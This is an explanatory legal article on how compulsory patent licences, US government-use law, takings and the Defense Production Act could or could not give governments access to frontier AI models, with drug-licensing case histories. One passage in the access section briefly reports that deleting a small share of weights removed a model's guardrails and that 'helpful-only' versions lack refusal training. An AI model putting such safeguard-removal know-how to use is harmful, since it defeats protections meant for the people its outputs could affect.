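# Compulsory licensing, march-in rights and the Defense Production Act as routes to public access to frontier AI

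## What access to a frontier model means and what law protects the model

Compulsory licensing, march-in rights and the US Defense Production Act are legal powers that let a government override a private owner's control of a technology. All three are decades older than today's AI and have mostly concerned medicines, metals and other physical goods. They now come up in arguments over frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build and run these models.

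In February 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept unrestricted military use of its technology, and officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Safety researchers outside the companies also want access, to test models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that developers currently decide whether these researchers get access and how much.

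The soldier and the safety researcher face the same obstacle: the model sits on servers that the company controls, and everyone else reaches it over a network. What would an order have to obtain?

### Levels of access

The two main parts of a running model are a file of weights and the inference software. The weights are the numbers that training produces, often many billions of them, and the software is a much smaller program that does the arithmetic.

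The shallowest level is application programming interface (API) access, in which the user sends inputs to the company's servers, which run the model and return outputs. This is enough for most practical work and many tests of behaviour, but the company sets the rate limits, screens inputs and outputs, and can replace the model or close the account. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that filters may hide what the model can do, and that rate limits may leave testers with too few samples for a statistically sound result.

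A government may want the same interface without the usage limits or safeguards. What an order would have to demand depends on how each restriction is imposed. Some are contract terms, such as Anthropic's refusal to let customers use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and a company can remove them without changing the model. Others are classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and a company can switch them off for a single customer. The rest come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests whatever the contract says. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, describes a hypothetical government that obtains an unrestricted contract and then finds that the model still refuses. The government would need a retrained model or a "helpful-only" version, which never went through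 the training that teaches refusal. Labs sometimes lend such versions to testers.

White-box access lets the tester inspect the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients (how the result would shift if each weight changed slightly), and retrain the model towards a goal the tester chooses. Charnock and colleagues place a "grey-box" level below this, with partial views of the internals and some retraining on custom data. Testers learn more this way than from outputs alone, and the developer can keep the weights by offering the tools through a special interface or inviting the testers on site. There is still some risk that a clever tester could work backwards from the model's internal values to details of its design and perhaps to some of the weights. Definitions also vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts access to the weights and architecture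 as part of white-box access, so an agreement for "white-box access" should specify whether the developer will hand over the weights.

Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model unobserved, duplicate it and alter it, and the developer cannot cut off access by closing an account. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, note that a holder can usually rewrite the inference software easily, although very small differences in it sometimes determine whether the model works properly. Trained-in refusals offer little protection against someone who holds the weights. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting just 3% of a model's weights removed its guardrails. The holder cannot keep the model current, however, and jhallard expects a seized model to fall behind the best commercial ones within a quarter.

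To repair the model properly or build its successor, a government would need the training code, the data and the help of the staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes access to source code, training data and internal documents as "outside-the-box" access, and reports that outsiders currently get very little of it. Even the complete set of files would leave out the know-how, the unwritten skill that makes a technology work in practice. jhallard writes that no lab has a settled recipe, and that success depends on the judgement of a few researchers and, to an embarrassing degree, on luck. In the same account, Meta hired stars from rival labs on pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had still not regained a place among the leaders by early 2026. jhallard is an insider and so has some reason to stress how much insiders matter, but Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem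 of the Takings Clause*, reaches much the same view from a legal perspective. Musser argues that AI progress comes more from data curation, heavy spending on computers, management and know-how than from inventions that could be defined on paper.

### Patents and copyright

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for about twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. A lab can patent some of its methods, such as a specific technique for training a model or running it cheaply. According to Musser, the application must define the invention precisely, and the invention must be more than an abstract idea. The bare description of a new algorithm or model architecture may fail the second requirement. The weights are a poor fit for a patent because they are the result of running a method once, not a method. A patent could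 cover the process that training code carries out, while copyright covers the text of the code.

Labs also have reasons not to apply for patents. Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025) lists several: the patent office may publish an application after as little as 18 months, the resulting patent may be narrow, and its owner would struggle to detect infringement inside a rival's closed system. In the United States, an invention made by an AI system alone cannot be patented, because the inventor must be human.

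Copyright protects original expression by human authors. It does not protect a lab's procedures, systems or methods of operation, even when they are written down. Training code is a clearer case because courts have long accepted source code as copyrightable, though there is now some doubt because software can write software. *Panel 5* (Tushnet, 2026) records a suggestion made at a conference that coverage may again be as unclear as it was before a federal commission took up software copyright in the 1970s. Inference software is probably copyrighted too, but that copyright gives a lab very little control because other programs can run the same weights.

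The law is less clear about the weights. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that copyright probably does not protect them. Their first argument is that the weights have no human author. In 2023 guidance, the US Copyright Office compared a person who prompts an AI system to someone giving instructions to a commissioned artist. The person is not the author of the result because the system determines how the instructions are carried out. Training seems similar. Engineers choose the data and the method, but an automated, partly random process sets the billions of values. If a person who prompts a system for a poem has too little control over the wording to be its author, the same is surely true of engineers and any particular weight.

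Their second ground is that weights are purely functional. Courts deny protection to the purely functional parts of software, and weights determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. A lab might instead describe its weights as a protected compilation of its training data, but Henderson and Lemley think this argument is unlikely to succeed. Labs mostly do not own the data, automated tools gather and filter it, and US law requires some creativity in the selection, which taking "everything available on the internet" does not show. The argument would also help the copyright owners who are suing AI companies, because they contend that the models are built out of their works.

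Object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, is numerical, functional and unreadable, like model weights. Yet a US appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) that copying it infringes copyright. Someone who takes a weights file likewise copies every number in it instead of borrowing a functional feature. Henderson and Lemley respond that object code is a translation of source code that programmers wrote by hand, whereas weights are not translated from any human-written text. This distinction seems right. *Apple v. Franklin* establishes that unreadable numbers can carry an author's expression, but a lab would still have to identify an author for its weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* suggests that the people with high-level control of the training process could count as authors, but finds it harder to overcome the objection that weights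 are functional.

That article presents a separate European right in databases as more promising. The right lasts 15 years and is based on investment instead of creativity. But the EU's Court of Justice counts money spent collecting existing material, not money spent creating material, and training a model looks a good deal like creation. In any case, only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold the right, so a lab based in California could not.

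Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also think copyright in weights is unlikely, but they acknowledge in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that there is no settled precedent on any of this. Models also memorise some of the works in their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) argues that whether the weights then contain a legal "copy" depends on whether one can reliably reproduce the work from them. Any copyright in that copy would ordinarily belong to whoever owns the original work, so the lab would gain nothing from it.

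### Secrecy and possession

The remaining protection is trade secret law, which covers information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, adds that outsiders must not be able to obtain the information readily by proper means. Unreleased weights easily meet this definition, and training code, data recipes and unpatented methods can too. The owner need not register or publish anything, and the law does not require a human creator. Musser concludes that trade secrets are often the only legal protection AI companies have for their intellectual property.

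Trade secret law protects less than a patent does. It forbids theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but the U.S. Code (2021) expressly allows reverse engineering and independent derivation, so a rival that independently develops the same training method may use it freely. The law also does not stop skilled people from changing jobs. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed, for the second time, a suit in which Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of encouraging new recruits to steal xAI's secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported that she held that asking a new hire about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. If a government takes a trade secret, the owner may be able to claim compensation.

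Publication permanently ends trade secret protection, so in practice a lab relies first on keeping the model's weights to itself. Copyright law did little to help Meta after unofficial copies of its Llama model appeared online in 2023. Meta sent takedown notices, but some recipients contested them, the copies multiplied, and eventually, Henderson and Lemley report, the company gave up. A lab that keeps its weights on its own servers does not have to rely on copyright, which may not cover them.

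### Permission and delivery

A government that lacks only the right to use a technology needs legal permission, which means the owner can no longer stop the government, or a company acting for it, from using what it already has or can make. If the government lacks the technology itself, it needs delivery, which means compelling the owner to hand over an object or perform a service.

A government with a licence on every patent a frontier lab owns could lawfully use the lab's patented training methods and hire contractors to do the same, but it would not have the model's weights. The patents, which anyone can already read, do not contain the weights, and the licence would not oblige the lab to copy, decrypt or explain the file that holds them. With enough computers, data and skilled people, the government could use the licensed methods to train its own model, but it would be a different model.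 A copyright licence would not provide access to the weights either. There may be no copyright in the weights to license, as Henderson and Lemley argue, and even if there is, the licence would only permit the government to copy a file it cannot reach.

Most of the powers that people propose to apply to AI companies grant permission to use intellectual property. A compulsory patent licence allows a government, or a firm it selects, to use a patented invention without the owner's consent, normally for payment. (The 2025–26 proposals for compulsory licences on copyrighted training data, such as the Indian one that SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* criticises, would instead give AI companies access to other people's works.) Government-use rules let a government use a patented or copyrighted work without asking first and compensate the owner afterwards. March-in rights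 let a US funding agency require licences on a subject invention, meaning one conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement.

The Defense Production Act governs delivery. Its priorities power puts a government order ahead of a company's other orders, and its allocations power lets the president direct the distribution of materials, services and facilities and attach conditions. A government can also acquire private property outright, which in the United States is a taking and requires just compensation. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, regards the priorities power as well established, but its clearest use is to give the government priority API access to the same product that every other customer gets. He thinks a demand would be harder to defend in court the further it moves from a product the company already sells.

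## Compulsory patent licences under the TRIPS agreement

Most countries' patent laws let the government license an invention over its owner's objection. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which took effect in 1995 and is administered by the World Trade Organization (WTO), limits how they may do so. WTO members must offer patents in all fields of technology for at least twenty years from filing, so a country cannot refuse to protect drugs or chips. Article 31 is the main provision for using a patented invention without the owner's consent. It covers licences to private firms as well as use by a government and its contractors. It applies only where a member's own law allows such use, so TRIPS places conditions on powers that governments already have and does not create new ones.

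### The conditions in Article 31

A government must consider each authorisation on its individual merits, which appears to rule out a single order covering every patent in an industry. In practice, governments have applied this rule more loosely. Ghana and Zimbabwe each licensed all antiretroviral drugs, the medicines that suppress HIV, according to *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19*.

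Before a government grants a compulsory licence, the proposed user must have asked the patent owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get one within a reasonable time. The treaty doesn't define "reasonable commercial terms" or "reasonable time". A government may skip this step in a national emergency or other extreme urgency, or when the use is public and non-commercial, but it must still inform the owner. The emergency clause only removes the duty to negotiate, so a country may grant a licence without an emergency, although people often read the clause as requiring one.

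The licence's scope and duration must be limited to what its purpose requires. It cannot be exclusive, so the patent owner can still sell the product and license others. The licensee can transfer it only with the business that uses it. Production must be mainly for the domestic market. The authorities must be able to terminate the licence if the circumstances that led to it end and are unlikely to recur, with some protection for the licensee, who may have built a factory in the meantime.

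The owner is entitled to "adequate remuneration", which must take account of the economic value of the licence. The treaty sets no percentage, and governments set royalties from 0.5% to 7% in the drug cases below. The owner can ask a court or another independent higher authority to review both the licence and the payment.

If a court or agency has found that the patent owner behaved anti-competitively, the government may drop the negotiation step and the home-market limit, and may take the misconduct into account when it sets the payment. A firm whose own patented improvement would infringe an earlier patent can also get a licence on that patent if the improvement is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. In return, the firm must offer to license its improvement to the owner of the earlier patent on reasonable terms.

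The rules are tighter for semiconductor technology. A government may license these patents only for public non-commercial use or to remedy a practice already found anti-competitive, and Article 37 extends the same conditions to protected chip layouts. The limit clearly covers the chips that train and run AI models. A ministry could authorise a contractor to make patented AI chips for a public research computer, but the contractor would need a factory able to make them, and few countries have one. Even in a severe shortage, the ministry could license the same patents to a domestic cloud company that wanted to sell computing time only if the patent owner had first lost a competition case.

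### Doha and the export problem

During the AIDS epidemic, developing and developed countries argued over how freely a government could use these rules for medicines. WTO trade ministers responded at Doha with the *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001), which says that each member has "the freedom to determine the grounds upon which such licences are granted" and may decide for itself what counts as a national emergency. Correa and Ido (2021) think the declaration's main contribution was to reaffirm flexibility that the treaty already contained. If they are right, the freedom to choose grounds comes from Article 31 itself and applies to AI patents as well as drug patents, though a government licensing an AI patent could rely less on the declaration's language about health.

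The ministers put off the problem of countries without drug factories. Such a country could license imports, but it needed a foreign manufacturer to supply them. If the drug was also under patent in the manufacturer's country, the manufacturer needed its own licence, which had to serve mainly its home market. IATP's *Implications of the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* explains that many countries without much of a drug industry therefore could not use compulsory licensing.

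Article 31bis, which began as a temporary waiver in 2003 and became part of the treaty in 2017, lifts the home-market limit for exported medicines. The importing country notifies the WTO of the drug and the quantity it expects to need. Unless it is a least-developed country, it must also show that it cannot make enough itself. The exporting country then licenses a manufacturer to produce only that quantity and ship all of it to the importer. The manufacturer must mark the packages, usually make the packages or pills look distinct, and post the quantities online before shipping.

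Rwanda and Canada were the first to use the system. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it wanted a combination AIDS pill from Apotex, a Canadian generic company, and Canada granted the licence that September. The first tablets reached Rwanda in September 2008, fourteen months after the notification, even though this was a single drug that Apotex already knew how to make. Apotex sent a second shipment in 2009.

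### What drug licences and threats achieved

Between November 2006 and January 2008, Thailand's government licensed itself to use the patents on seven drugs. The first was efavirenz, an HIV drug. The government had tried and failed to negotiate a lower price with the patent owner, Merck, in 2004 and 2005. Merck had been charging 1,400 baht per patient per month. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *Thailand Compulsory License On AIDS Drug Prompts Policy Debate* (2006), Merck responded to the licence by offering a price of 550 baht, just below the 560 at which the state drug maker could supply a generic. KFF Health News later gave the agreed price as 767 baht. On either figure, the price fell by at least 45%. The government set Merck's royalty at 0.5% of the generic's sales.

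Indian companies already made generic efavirenz, and the first imports arrived within a month. The generic HIV combination lopinavir/ritonavir took twelve months to arrive, and the generic heart drug clopidogrel took twenty.

*Government use licenses in Thailand* (Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues, 2011) estimated that the seven licences would bring treatment to 84,158 more patients over five years, with a net benefit to society of $132.4 million. About half of that came from efavirenz. Much of the estimate is projection, because generic versions of three of the cancer drugs had not yet arrived when the team collected its data. The team also worked for the ministry that had issued the licences. Later patient numbers support the efavirenz part of the estimate. Public Citizen's *Examples of compulsory licensing for pharmaceuticals* records a rise from 4,539 to 29,360 patients by 2010.

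Thailand also met retaliation. Abbott, which sold lopinavir/ritonavir as Kaletra, withdrew its applications to market seven new drugs there. The US Trade Representative cited the licences when it moved Thailand to a more serious watch list, and it also ended duty-free entry for three Thai products. *Government use licenses in Thailand* (Wibulpolprasert, Chokevivat and colleagues, 2011) presents the tariff change as part of the backlash. Two of its authors had helped to run the licensing programme. Yamabhai and colleagues found that nobody had produced evidence linking the tariff change to the licences. Exports of the three products to the United States fell, while Thailand's total exports kept growing.

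Thailand never had to use its licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib. The government suspended the licence after Novartis agreed to give the drug free to patients from households earning less than 1.7 million baht a year.

Brazil went further using only the threat of compulsory licences. From 2001 its health ministry repeatedly warned that it would license HIV drugs, and it negotiated lower prices on five of them. In June 2005 it gave Abbott ten days to cut the price of Kaletra, then $1.17 a unit, and said that a government laboratory could make it for $0.68 within a year, according to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop. No licence followed. *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil* (Nunn, Fonseca and colleagues, 2007) found that by 2006 Brazil was paying $1,380 per patient per year for the drug, 72% less than other middle-income countries. It estimated that falling prices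 of patented HIV drugs saved Brazil $1.2 billion between 2001 and 2005. The threats don't account for all of those savings, since generic competition was also growing worldwide.

Efavirenz was the exception. Patent Baristas reported that Merck charged Brazil $1.59 a pill and Thailand $0.65, and Brazil demanded the Thai price. Merck replied that Thailand had far more HIV and that emerging economies should help pay for future drugs, but offered a 30% discount. Brazil rejected the offer and issued a compulsory licence the next day, in May 2007, according to aidsmap's *Brazil issues compulsory license on efavirenz*. The royalty was 1.5%, and Brazil expected to save about $30 million in the first year. It bought generics from India until a public laboratory could make the drug.

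The laboratory could do this because Brazilian chemists had years of practice copying drugs. Cassier and Correa (2008) describe how public and private laboratories worked out the synthesis, formulation and quality tests and exchanged what they learned. Anyone could buy the pill and analyse it, and *Pharmaceutical Patent Law In-the-Making* recounts that in 2006 a court confirmed that a public laboratory could reverse-engineer a patented medicine and register the result as a generic.

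Brazil had less bargaining power when it could not easily turn to another supplier. Nunn and colleagues found that the country had won its best prices on drugs for which generic competition was emerging. For tenofovir, it paid $1,327 per patient per year even after negotiating, compared with an average of $1,186 in middle-income countries.

India's 2012 licence, by contrast, began with an application from a private company, Natco, which had failed to get a voluntary licence from Bayer on sorafenib, a kidney and liver cancer drug sold as Nexavar. Public Citizen reports an estimated price cut of 97%, from $5,500 to $175 per patient per month. India's patent controller set the royalty at 6% of Natco's net sales, an appeal board raised it to 7%, and the courts let the licence stand.

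### Vaccines and missing know-how

A good generic drug maker can work out most of what it needs to copy a pill from the pill itself and its patent. Vaccines based on mRNA, the molecule that tells cells which protein to make, are harder to copy because so much depends on how they are produced. In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that the WTO suspend its rules on patents, trade secrets and some other rights for COVID-19 products.

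Members settled for much less in the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022). A developing country may license the patents it needs to make COVID-19 vaccines, including those on ingredients and processes, without first negotiating with the patent holders. It may export any share of the output to other developing countries, and it may act by executive order if it has no licensing statute. These terms last until June 2027. KEI's *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022) calls the result "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver". That description seems fair, because most of the other terms restate what Article 31 already allowed.

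The decision does not require anyone to share know-how. Its only provision on undisclosed information concerns the test data that companies submit to drug regulators, which must not prevent rapid approval of a vaccine made under the decision.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had meanwhile set up an mRNA vaccine hub in South Africa, led by the Cape Town company Afrigen. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but it declined to teach Afrigen how to make the vaccine. Missing know-how was therefore a bigger obstacle for the hub than patents. Afrigen's scientists worked from published information and had made laboratory quantities of their own version by early 2022, but they still had no approved vaccine when the WHO declared the emergency over in May 2023. Even the full waiver that India and South Africa wanted would not have given Afrigen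 Moderna's know-how, because ending legal protection for a trade secret does not disclose it.

### The EU's crisis licence

The European Union chose not to close this gap when it created a crisis licence in *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025). Since 19 January 2026, the European Commission has been able to grant one licence valid in every member state, where previously each country had to issue its own.

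The Commission can act only after the EU has formally declared one of three kinds of crisis:

- a public health emergency, which the Commission recognises;
- an emergency framework for supplying medical products, which the Council of member governments activates;
- an "internal market emergency", also activated by the Council, when a crisis severely disrupts free movement or supply chains.

The Commission must also conclude that supplying a product indispensable to the response requires the patented invention, and that no voluntary agreement or other means could secure the product in time. The patent owner has a right to comment. The licensee may not export and must pay a sum set by the Commission, which takes into account any public funding the invention received. The licence ends automatically when the crisis does.

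The regulation excludes defence-related products. A Council statement from May 2025, reposted by Cibeles, adds gas and chips to the exclusions. The final text has much the same effect indirectly, because a licence cannot cover goods that fall outside the emergency law that triggered it. EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures* states that the internal market law does not apply to medicines, semiconductors, energy or defence items. Medicines can still be licensed under the two health triggers. Chips for medical equipment may be covered later, since the Commission has to consider them when it reviews the list of triggers by the end of 2027.

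The regulation "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets", which Preiss (2025), in *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill*, called a win for companies like Pfizer and Moderna. However, Article 13 forbids both the owner and the licensee to undermine the licensing process by any act or omission, and ECTA (2026), an association of intellectual property practitioners, asks how this fits with the protection of secrets. A patent owner probably would not breach Article 13 by refusing to explain its process, because the exemption for trade secrets is so explicit. Even if it did, the regulation's fines apply only to licensees, so the owner would face no stated penalty.

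### A frontier model under TRIPS

If a country with no frontier lab wanted a model that a US company runs on servers in the United States, finding legal grounds for a licence would be the easiest step. WIPO's *Draft reference document on the exception regarding compulsory licenses* (2019) records that Brazil's law, for instance, allows one for abuse of economic power or where the owner leaves market needs unmet.

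The next step is to find a patent in the country concerned, because patents are national. If the lab never filed there, local engineers may already use its published methods without permission. If it did file, a licence would let local companies use those methods but would not give them the lab's weights. The licence would presumably have to cover the weights of any model they trained with those methods, because Article 28 extends a process patent to products obtained directly by the process, although it is unclear whether weights count as a "product". Article 29 requires an applicant to disclose an invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but that duty covers only the invention in the application, not the lab's secrets.

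The comparison with efavirenz is discouraging. Brazil could buy the same molecule from an Indian factory, and its chemists could analyse the pill, but nobody sells a generic copy of a closed model. The closest equivalent to analysing the pill is training another model to imitate answers collected through the closed model's API, which produces a different model and usually breaks the developer's terms of use. The home-market limit would also restrict countries that wanted to pool their computers under one licence, and Article 31bis would not help them because it covers only pharmaceutical products.

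Article 39, which covers trade secrets, obliges members to let companies prevent others from acquiring or using their secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". That part of the treaty has no equivalent of Article 31, which sets out when a government may override a patent. A lab would argue that because the treaty has such a rule for patents and none for secrets, a government may not override secrets at all. A government would reply that Article 39 is aimed at commercial misconduct, such as breach of contract or breach of confidence, and that an order under a public statute is neither. The government's reading fits the wording better, but winning the argument would only remove an objection under the treaty. The order would still have to come from national law and bind someone who holds the weights.

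Article 73 similarly excuses action that a member "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain settings. The most relevant are the supply of goods to a military establishment and "war or other emergency in international relations". A shortage of good AI models does not obviously fit either. In 2020 a WTO panel applied Article 73 for the first time, in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over pirated sports broadcasts. The panel examined for itself whether an emergency existed, and it rejected part of the Saudi defence because it found no plausible connection to security. A country in a real conflict could probably use the exception to disregard a lab's patents or secrets. The lab's home government could use the same article to withhold any information whose disclosure it considered contrary to its own security.

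One provision of TRIPS, Article 66.2, requires developed countries to give their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least-developed countries. It places no duty on the companies, and a middle-income country like Brazil or Thailand would not qualify.

That leaves bargaining, in which a government with a large market could threaten a licence, along with any other measures its law allows, and ask for cheaper API access or a copy of the model hosted on its own territory. The drug cases suggest that such threats work when the government has an alternative. If the alternative is a weaker model whose weights are already public, the government needs no compulsory licence to use it, and the lab can judge how much the difference between the two models is worth. The lab's counter-threat would also be stronger than Abbott's was. Abbott withheld seven new drugs from Thailand but could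 not recall the Kaletra already in Thai pharmacies, whereas an AI company can cut off a country's access to a model the same day.

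## Government use without permission, and what it must pay

Brazil and Thailand were bargaining with foreign companies, whereas most frontier labs are in the United States. Since 1910, a US law has let the government use a patented invention without permission and pay afterwards. That law, section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, now also covers copyrights and chip layouts. It does not cover trade secrets, which include nearly everything valuable about a closed model. The US Constitution lets the government take private property, including trade secrets, but requires it to pay, and the price depends heavily on who else gets to see the secret.

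### How section 1498 works

Before 1910, an inventor had no claim when the government used a patent, because nobody may sue the United States in its own courts without its consent. Congress then gave that consent. The U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* provides that when the government uses a patent, the owner's remedy is to sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. The section is still written as a rule about lawsuits and does not state that the government may use patents.

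An agency, or a company working for it, starts making or using the invention. *§ 1498* (Adamczyk, Lewis and Morrison, 2021), a guide from a New York University law clinic, explains that the agency need not notify the owner, negotiate first or declare an emergency. Any official acting in an official capacity can make the decision. In one case, an army optometrist and other fairly junior officials started the purchase. The owner cannot get an injunction, which is a court order to stop the use. If the owner sues the contractor, the court dismisses the case, and the owner can only sue the government.

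In court, the owner must show that the government's use falls within the patent, and the government may argue that the patent office should not have granted it. Adamczyk and colleagues note that more than 40% of such challenges succeed in ordinary patent cases. An owner who loses on either point gets nothing. One inventor had shown the US Army a lead-free bullet, and a court awarded him 1.4 cents for every round of a similar bullet that the army developed. In 2016 an appeals court overturned the award because it found that the army's bullet did not infringe the patent.

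Contractors have the same protection if they act "for the Government" and with its "authorization or consent", which can be given afterwards. Almost anything an agency buys for its own use qualifies. The courts have also applied the protection more broadly. When the Federal Reserve Banks bought fraud-detection software that used another company's patented method, the Treasury's support was enough to protect both the banks and their supplier, because catching cheque fraud benefited the whole country. Purely private use is the least likely to qualify. An agency could therefore hire a safety laboratory to apply a patented testing method, but a university group that applied the method on its own initiative would have no protection. Adamczyk and colleagues think an agency might be able to authorise an entire industry at once, though no agency has tried.

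Many federal contracts also require the contractor to reimburse the government for patent claims. A small research group would want the agency to waive that requirement before work began.

Congress extended section 1498 to copyright in 1960 on similar terms, and later to chip layouts. An agency that already had a lab's inference software on its machines could let a contractor copy and adapt it, and the lab could claim only money for the infringement. The lab might still sue for breach of the contract that gave the agency the software, since section 1498 covers only infringement. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

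### A century of use and threats

In early 1917 the US Army and Navy needed thousands of aircraft, and two companies could obstruct anyone who built them. Wright-Martin owned the Wright brothers' patent, and Curtiss owned several others. In March, Congress set aside $1 million to buy or condemn the basic patents. Under that pressure, the manufacturers formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association in July, a pool whose members licensed their patents to one another. Members paid $200 per aircraft, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss until each had collected $2 million.

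The pool removed the threat of lawsuits within months, but it could not supply designs that American firms had never developed. The main combat aircraft they built during the war was the British DH-4, and they worked from a sample shipped over from Britain.

According to KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*, Congress extended the 1910 law to contractors in 1918 and addressed them again in 1942, when a Senate report gave the purpose as "[t]o clarify existing legislation". Military buying has produced much of the litigation since. Adamczyk and colleagues report that the Defense Department and the Veterans Administration used the section in the twentieth century to buy cheap generic drugs.

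The best-known threat came in 2001, when officials feared anthrax attacks and wanted a national stockpile of ciprofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold as Cipro. Bayer said it would need almost two years to make enough, and it would not license other manufacturers. One generic company estimated that it could make enough in three months. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, talked about bypassing the patent. Bayer then increased production and cut its price from the $1.83 a pill the government normally paid to $0.95. Thompson and other officials later denied having made the threat, which they had a reason to do because the administration was then opposing the use of similar powers by poorer countries. Most accounts credit section 1498 with the result, but the generic company's three-month offer must have helped considerably too.

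When a case does reach the question of price, the court looks first at what the owner has charged other licensees. Failing that, it imagines a negotiation between a willing buyer and a willing seller. *Leesona v. United States* (1979) is the standard example. The government had agreed to buy rechargeable metal-air batteries from Leesona, which owned the patents, but then gave the contract to a cheaper bidder. The court awarded Leesona 10% of the cheaper company's revenue and checked that figure against two limits:

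- The ceiling was the money the government had saved by choosing the lower bid.
- The floor was a slice of Leesona's development costs, less whatever the government had already contributed, plus a reasonable profit. The slice matched this purchase's share of all the sales Leesona could expect during the life of the patents.

Awards to patent owners rarely exceed 10% of the contractor's revenue, according to Adamczyk and colleagues. In a case over army eyewear, the court refused to add the owner's lost profits to the award. Awards are modest because the owner loses little. The patent stays in force against everyone else, and its contents were already public.

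### Licences for a single technology

Congress has twice written a licensing clause for a single field. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the Atomic Energy Commission declare a patent "affected with the public interest" if the invention was of primary importance to atomic energy and licensing it was of primary importance to the Act's aims. The Commission could then use the invention, and companies doing nuclear work could apply for non-exclusive licences. If the parties could not agree on a royalty, the Commission set one. The clause covered only patents applied for before a cut-off date, which Congress extended several times, finally to September 1979. The Act abolished patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons and offered their inventors an award instead.

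The Clean Air Act's 1970 clause is narrower. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must ask the Attorney General to find that a company needs a patent to meet certain emission limits, that the patent is not otherwise reasonably available, that no reasonable alternative exists, and that withholding it may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. A federal court may then order a licence and set its terms. There is little record of either clause being used.

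The clean-air approach would suit AI safety methods better than AI models. If a law required every lab to install a certain kind of monitoring, and one lab owned the patent on the only good method, a clause like this would stop that lab from pricing out its rivals. It would not require anyone to explain how the method works in practice. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the Atomic Energy Act for the opposite purpose, as a precedent for classifying AI research so that it does not spread.

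### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

An owner whose trade secret the government has used must find another basis for suing. In *Demodulation, Inc. v. United States* (2014), a maker of microwire, a glass-coated metal filament, sought $50 million from the government for allegedly stealing its research. The Court of Federal Claims held that the company could pursue its patent claims only under section 1498. Misuse of its trade secrets could be a breach of contract if the government had agreed to keep them confidential. Otherwise, officials who exceeded their authority committed a tort, a civil wrong outside this court's jurisdiction, while authorised use may have been a taking of property, for which the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause requires just compensation. The judge let the takings claim go forward because a defence research official had allegedly told the company that the government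 "had a right to take Demodulation's technology".

A company that sues the government in the wrong court can lose years. The US Navy had detailed drawings of the Mark V, a fast boat for special forces, from the company that built it. The drawings carried a notice restricting their use, but from 2004 the Navy passed them to other contractors without the builder's consent. A boatbuilder called U.S. Marine sued in an ordinary federal court and won damages. According to Justia's *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013), an appeals court threw out the award because only the Court of Federal Claims could hear the case. The Navy already had the drawings, however, and none of these cases shows how an agency might obtain a secret that its owner has never handed over.

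Owners cannot bring every intellectual property claim as a takings claim. In June 2026 a federal appeals court held that a computer scientist suing the government over copyright had to do so under section 1498, as Mealey's *Federal Circuit* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court has never clearly decided whether the Takings Clause covers patents, according to *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, an analysis by the law firm MBHB. The Court held in 1984, in a dispute over weedkiller, that the clause covers trade secrets.

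### The pesticide data scheme

A 1947 US law required companies to register a pesticide before selling it and to supply test data on request. It barred officials from revealing the formula but had no rule about safety data. There is some evidence that officials routinely used one company's tests to approve another company's similar product.

In 1972 Congress turned this labelling law into a regulatory system run by the EPA. The agency now had to find that a pesticide would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" before registering it. It could use one company's data to assess a later applicant if the applicant offered to pay, and it would set the price if the two disagreed. But if a company claimed its data as a trade secret, the EPA could not publish the data or use them for anyone else without the company's consent. Companies claimed that their safety tests were trade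 secrets, and several courts agreed. New registrations "ground to a virtual halt", according to a Senate report.

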